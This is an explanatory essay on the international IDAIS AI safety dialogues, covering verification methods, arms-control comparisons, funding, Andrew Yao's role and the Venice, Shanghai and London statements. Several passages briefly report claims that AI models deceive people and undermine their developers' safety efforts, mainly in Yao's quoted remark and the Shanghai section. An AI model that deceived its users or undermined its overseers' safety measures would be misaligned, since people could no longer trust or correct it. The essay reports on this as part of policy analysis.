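Anthropic's redactions show why the signatories wanted research on verification. Developers have good commercial reasons to hide their methods, and states have military ones. The signatories hoped for techniques that would let states check a developer's test results and safeguards, and perhaps one day check each other's declarations of large training runs. They mentioned audits, software records and mechanisms on AI chips.

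Auditors can interview staff, repeat tests and check whether a safeguard is switched on. Of the three, only auditors can judge whether an argument makes sense. But they depend on what the company shows them, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's auditors into its leading laboratories soon.

A software record, or audit trail, can prove that nobody has altered a model's recorded history. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry would invalidate every later code. But the record can't prove that the company logged everything.

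Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would later examine some of the chips and check that the snapshots match the training runs the owner had declared. If 1% of a country's chips were working on a secret model, inspectors who examined 500 chips at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one of those. They would need a complete list of chips to draw from, and they would learn how a model was trained but not whether it is safe.

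Both sides would also have to trust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoors. A mechanism that one country designs alone will look like spyware to the other, which supports the signatories' advice to work together both to develop such methods and to try to break them.

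The hope of checking a claim without seeing the secrets behind it goes back to Andrew Yao, one of the conveners. In 1982 he asked how two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. Suppose Alice has 7 million and Bob has 4 million. Alice sets out closed boxes numbered 1 to 10, with a note reading "yes" in boxes 1 to 7 and "no" in the rest. Bob opens only box 4 while Alice looks away, and they destroy the others. He finds "yes", so he knows that Alice has at least as much as he does, but not how much she has. He tells Alice the answer, but she doesn't learn which box he opened. Yao showed how to get the same result with encryption instead of boxes, and the problem became one of the starting points of the field of secure computation.

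An AI developer and a government are in a similar position. The government may have secret questions about biological weapons that it doesn't want to share with the developer, who doesn't want to share the model's weights. Secure computation could let both learn only whether the model's score was above a threshold. It is not known who drafted the Venice passage on "privacy-preserving" verification, so Yao's presence may be a coincidence.

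The millionaires' problem also has a weakness that applies to AI. Alice can lie about her wealth when she fills the boxes, and a company could likewise submit a weaker model than the one it uses. The calculation would be correct but wouldn't show whether the model in use is safe. The method therefore needs an additional safeguard, such as a chip that certifies which model is running. Computing time is another obstacle. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had run correctly, without revealing the parameters, in just under 15 minutes per run. Frontier models are much larger and answer millions of questions a day.

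Researchers disagree about how close verification is to being useful. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager (who signed in Venice) and colleagues, concludes that states could verify many important agreements without speculative advances in technology, although this would take a lot of preparation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that it is too early to talk about verification, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods of measuring the risk. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish their evidence. Both views can be right, because it is much easier to verify the size of a training run than the safety of the resulting model.

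### Does arms control offer a precedent?

The signatories end their statement by noting that trusted verification methods have let rival states make agreements before. They presumably had nuclear arms control in mind. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the trap of the nuclear analogy"), argue that comparing AI to nuclear technology is misleading. They name Bengio among those who want to control AI as states control nuclear technology, but they do not discuss the Venice statement.

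Su and Jia, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, draw several contrasts between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials such as uranium and plutonium, and large facilities that inspectors can watch. AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and spreads much more easily. Nuclear regulators also know what the danger is, even if they don't know where it is. With AI, regulators and developers have a "shared ignorance" (共同无知) of both. Su and Jia add that the Cold War had two largely separate blocs, whereas China and the United States depend on each other economically and many other countries matter.

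The argument about materials is weaker for frontier models, because training one takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that are hard to hide. Once a model is trained, though, its weights are a file, and no inspector can count the copies. The argument about ignorance is stronger, because an arms inspector can count missiles, but nobody knows what to count to establish that a model is safe.

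Arms control history supports a more modest version of the signatories' hope, in which an AI treaty would begin with things that states can check, such as large training runs. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years.

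### Who would pay for the research?

The signatories wanted governments, philanthropists and companies to set up Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. While drafting, they apparently dropped the one-third target from Ditchley, which called for leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and for governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in *Science* by 25 authors including all four conveners, makes nearly the same demand. It appeared in May 2024, but a first version came out within days of the Ditchley meeting, so it isn't clear which text had the figure first.

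The *Noema* version calls for more than either of these. A company could have met the Ditchley target by paying its own safety team, but the money in the Venice proposal would go to independent funds. The published text gives no number, so nobody can say whether governments have complied.

Safety spending has almost certainly not come close to a third. There is no reliable total, because companies don't report it separately. The *Science* paper estimated that 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, but this is only a rough guide to spending. One of the closest matches to the proposed funds is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with partners including the Canadian government, companies and philanthropists. It began with £15 million, or about $20 million. If a single company spent $10 billion a year on AI research, a third of its budget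 would be more than 150 times the project's initial funding.

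## What part did Andrew Yao and the other conveners play, before and after Venice?

Andrew Yao is known for his work in the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how efficiently. A native of Shanghai, he moved to the United States in 1967, worked at several American universities and won the Turing Award in 2000. He returned to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua University and is still the only Chinese winner of the award, according to Jin's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (2025).

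Much of his standing in China comes from teaching. His institute at Tsinghua runs the Yao Class, which Singer and colleagues call one of the country's top undergraduate programmes in science and engineering. Its graduates have gone on to leading AI start-ups and research institutes, so some of the people now building AI in China are his former students. He also heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which bears his Chinese given name. In 2024 Xi Jinping praised his scientific work in a public letter.

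### Yao's warnings about AI

Yao's earliest known public warnings about AI date from October 2023. He co-wrote "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", the first version of the *Science* paper on extreme risks, and signed the Ditchley statement, which came out about a week later. In a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai the following July, quoted by Singer and colleagues, he was much blunter: "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans, and thought the destruction could come from the machines themselves or from malicious people using them.

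Sun (2024), in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, reported only Yao's milder remarks from the conference. These included the one in the headline and a statement Yao attributed to Alan Turing, that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power.

Yao's most quoted remark is also the hardest to trace. At a panel on Capitol Hill in spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted him as saying, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Sanders gave no source, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. *Promising signals on AI governance from China*, an online summary of a policy memo, traces the words to a *South China Morning Post* report from some time after February 2025. The quotation is therefore third-hand, and it isn't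 clear where Yao said it or in what language. The idea fits his other statements, but the exact wording is somewhat uncertain.

In July 2025 Yao, drawing on his own field, told Jin that AI safety lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. A mathematician can prove that a standard sorting algorithm will put any list of a million items in order, even one nobody has tried, with at most about 20 million comparisons. Nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large language model will behave.

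Zeng Yi, who also signed in Venice, doubts that such a proof is possible. At the Sanders panel he cited Gödel and Turing, who showed in the 1930s that mathematics has limits, and concluded that developers can only maximise safety. His conclusion goes further than their theorems. Turing showed that no single method can predict for every program whether it will stop, but people do prove things about particular programs. The practical obstacles are that a model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and that nobody has defined "safe" precisely enough to prove it.

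At a forum in Yunnan in December 2025, Yao also warned that people could misuse language models to help make harmful DNA, and he proposed screening systems that would combine biology with cryptography (Sun and Zhao, 2025, *Scientists Discuss Future of Science and AI*). Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. But customers want to keep their designs secret, and a published list would be a guide for terrorists. Cryptography could let a company find a match without either side revealing its data, much as in Yao's millionaires' problem.

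These statements probably don't show a change of mind. Yao is not known to have dismissed the danger earlier, so October 2023 looks like the first time he spoke up. He could have worried about AI for years before that, or only for a few months.

### His part in the Venice meeting

Yao convened the Venice meeting with the three other conveners, attended it and signed the statement. He Tianxing, who works at both Yao's Tsinghua institute and his Shanghai one, also attended and signed. Very little else is known, because the organisers have never said who drafted which proposal.

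Any of the participants, including Yao and Russell, could have suggested the wording of the demand for a quantitative analysis of a system's safety. Yao complained about the lack of guarantees, but he did so ten months after Venice. Russell had been demanding proof of safety from developers since at least 2023.

Yao's work as a host after Venice is easier to document. In February 2025, his Shanghai institute co-hosted the Paris event at which a group of Chinese institutions launched their counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. It also co-hosted the fourth IDAIS meeting that July. In March 2026, a month before the fifth meeting, Fynn Heide led a Safe AI Forum delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with him, according to Tsinghua IIIS. The dialogues need a Chinese partner whom officials trust, and Yao has repeatedly filled that role.

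### What Bengio, Russell and Zhang brought

Of the conveners, Stuart Russell had worked on the problem the longest. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Russell (2023) said that his research over the previous decade had focused on how people can keep control of machines more powerful than themselves. His Berkeley centre also helped to run the first dialogue. In Shanghai in July 2025, he was still arguing that developers should put safety ahead of the race to build ever more advanced "black-box" systems, as he told Jin Yezi in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First* (2025).

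Yoshua Bengio had the closest links to Western governments. At the Bletchley summit, Britain announced that he would lead what became the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Zhang was a senior adviser to the report and Zeng sat on its expert panel, so the scientists had a second place to work together, this time with official backing. In June 2025 Bengio also announced LawZero, a non-profit that is building Scientist AI, a system to act as a guardrail for more autonomous AI. LawZero had raised $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, according to *AI教父:AI模型已出现欺骗、撒谎等危险行为* (Nolan, 2025).

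Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, was more enthusiastic about the technology. In *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024) ("Some views on the development of AI"), dated three months after the Beijing dialogue, he predicted AI agents that would write code, use tools and upgrade themselves to a high degree. The first of the Beijing red lines, which he had signed, forbids systems to improve themselves unless humans explicitly approve and help. The two positions are compatible if people approve each upgrade, but the industry is trying to build systems close to those the red lines forbid.

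Some Venice signatories disagreed about open models. Bengio has warned that publishing the weights of very capable models could lead to catastrophe. Five months after they both signed the statement, Fu Ying challenged him on this in the *South China Morning Post*. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness also helps people find problems. The disagreement also has a commercial side, because many of the leading open models are Chinese.

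### Yao's access to the Chinese government

Yao gave a keynote speech at the Paris launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Singer and colleagues, whose study draws on interviews with dozens of people and remains the best source on the association, name Yao, Fu, Xue Lan and Zeng as the notable figures behind it. All four had signed the consensus in Venice.

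The association brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and research groups under the industry ministry, and its main job is to represent China abroad. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. The Chinese association does not test models, though some of its members do. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

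Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership, and Tsinghua's do so more than most, but Yao's own access is easy to overstate. Singer and colleagues list official advisory roles for Xue and Zeng, but for Yao they list his scientific standing, his institutes and the letter from Xi. The letter shows that the leadership respects him, not that anyone in Beijing asks for his advice on AI risk.

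Fu says the association has government support, but outsiders don't seem to know which ministry provides it. Singer and colleagues think that China supports it mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, and that people worried about catastrophic risks are a minority in policy circles focused on growth. The association's dealings with Americans are awkward because the United States has put the Beijing Academy on a trade blacklist.

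### Did governments use the statements?

Zhang has made the strongest claim for the dialogues' influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the press release on the Venice meeting, he said that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy. He named no law or policy. He was speaking as the Venice statement came out, so he can only have meant the earlier statements from Ditchley and Beijing.

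No published law or regulation, Chinese or Western, is known to cite an IDAIS statement. The closest sign of influence is the declaration that the Chinese association presented in Paris. Its English version mentions red lines and includes a request for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, which is very close to the Venice wording. The Chinese version contains only a request for early warning of such systems, without thresholds. The English wording probably came from the dialogues, since so many of the same people were involved. But the association is not a ministry, and the version that Chinese officials would read lacks the more specific commitment to thresholds.

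Official texts are harder to link to the conveners. In July 2024, before Venice, the Communist Party leadership set the goal of an AI safety supervision system. In April 2025, after a Politburo study session on AI, the official summary called for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the association's members may be influencing the leadership. It is weak evidence, because a government worried about any new technology would want much the same things. AI Safety in China reported that by September 2026 China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and AI-enabled biological risks. But models had become far more capable by then, and officials could have reached that view without the scientists.

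In one case the influence may have run in the opposite direction. In July 2024, two months before Venice, several Chinese institutions published a paper that described AI safety as a global public good. Xue Lan, its lead drafter, then signed the Venice statement, which has the same idea in its title. The phrase has since become part of Chinese diplomacy. An article from Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre that Fu leads, presents it as China's position and links it to the argument that a few nations should not monopolise the governance of AI risks. According to Geopolitechs (2025), Premier Li Qiang used his speech at the 2025 World AI Conference to describe AI itself as a public good that everyone should be able to use, a view that does not commit a government to doing anything about safety.

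Company commitments on AI safety are a better-documented example of an idea reaching China from abroad. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. Later, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic set of commitments through an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues conclude that foreign ideas can spread in China without a treaty when they fit its national interest.

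This is roughly what one would expect from Track II diplomacy. The participants can't commit anyone, so they have to persuade officials afterwards, usually in private. Drawing on research into such diplomacy and similar events, Guest and two colleagues made the modest claim that safety dialogues are "a promising way to reduce large-scale risks", and warned that badly planned ones can do harm. One of the three, Heide, now runs IDAIS.

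Public contact can also draw political criticism. After Xue and Zeng spoke by video link at the Sanders panel, Fox News reported that the senator was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials, and a *Washington Post* editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Less than five months later, he announced that the United States had proposed an alert system to China. He apparently saw the alert system as compatible with American dominance, so the scientists may not need to persuade officials to stop competing.

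### Shanghai: evidence of deception

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Hinton, Yao and Russell attended in person and Bengio remotely, according to Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*. The signatories focused on keeping advanced AI under human control. In Venice the scientists had mostly warned about what future systems might do, but in Shanghai they pointed to case studies and wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

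They again asked developers to test their models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards. They also wanted global red lines that others could verify, with an international body to coordinate the work. Their new request was for "safe-by-design" systems, which developers make safe from the start instead of adding safeguards later. Russell and Bengio were both working on such approaches.

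### London: attacks by non-state actors

All four conveners met again at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, this time on the much narrower subject of AI-driven attacks that could cause widespread harm to society. The signatories predicted that terrorists, criminals and lone individuals with very little capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and they thought some damage was already likely. Biology was their next concern, because in two years AI models had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) has the text in both languages.

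Their main legal proposal is for governments and developers to agree on thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities. A model that crossed one would have to undergo testing and might have to wait for release. If a model could find serious flaws in every major operating system, the London plan would give trusted security teams access first so they could repair the flaws before everyone else got it. The signatories considered delay especially important for open models, because nobody can recall them. On this point the text is closer to Bengio's view than to Fu's.

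The signatories wanted these rules "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but they didn't specify whether the parties would be only states or also companies. This matters a great deal because a treaty between the United States and China would be far harder to get than a contract between a government and its own developers.

For biology, they asked governments to require DNA screening and coordinate it internationally. Yao had proposed a method for it four months earlier. This is the closest match between his own proposals and an IDAIS text, but biosecurity experts had been calling for screening for years, and again nobody has said who drafted the passage.

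The English version says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither version gives a source for its figures, which seem to be rhetorical.

The table compares the main Venice proposals with what the scientists asked for later. For Shanghai, it covers only the main requests in the organisers' summary.

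| Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International body | Kept, for standards and verification | No new body; arrangements between leading AI countries |
| Registration and incident reporting | Not a main request | No registration; sharing of cyber threat information |
| Safety cases above a threshold | Safety assurance through testing and monitoring | Testing and possible delay above a threshold; no safety cases |
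| Ways for states to check each other's claims | Kept, as verifiable red lines | Dropped; countries build their own testing capacity |
| Global funds for safety and verification | Not a main request | Government money for research, but no global fund |
| A regime to prevent models that could cause a global catastrophe | Not a main request | Dropped |

The biggest change from Venice to London is that the developer of a powerful model no longer has to show that it is safe. Instead, testers look for particular dangerous abilities, and the model can be released after a delay if nothing prevents it. This is much easier to carry out, because testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but nobody yet knows how to prove that it will never escape control.

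The London proposals also suit rivals better. A criminal group with a powerful hacking tool threatens both the United States and China, and each country can test its own models at home without trusting the other's laboratories. But the signatories left out verification, which would be the most important problem if one country suspected the other of building something dangerous. They still worried about loss of control, which they named among the risks ahead.
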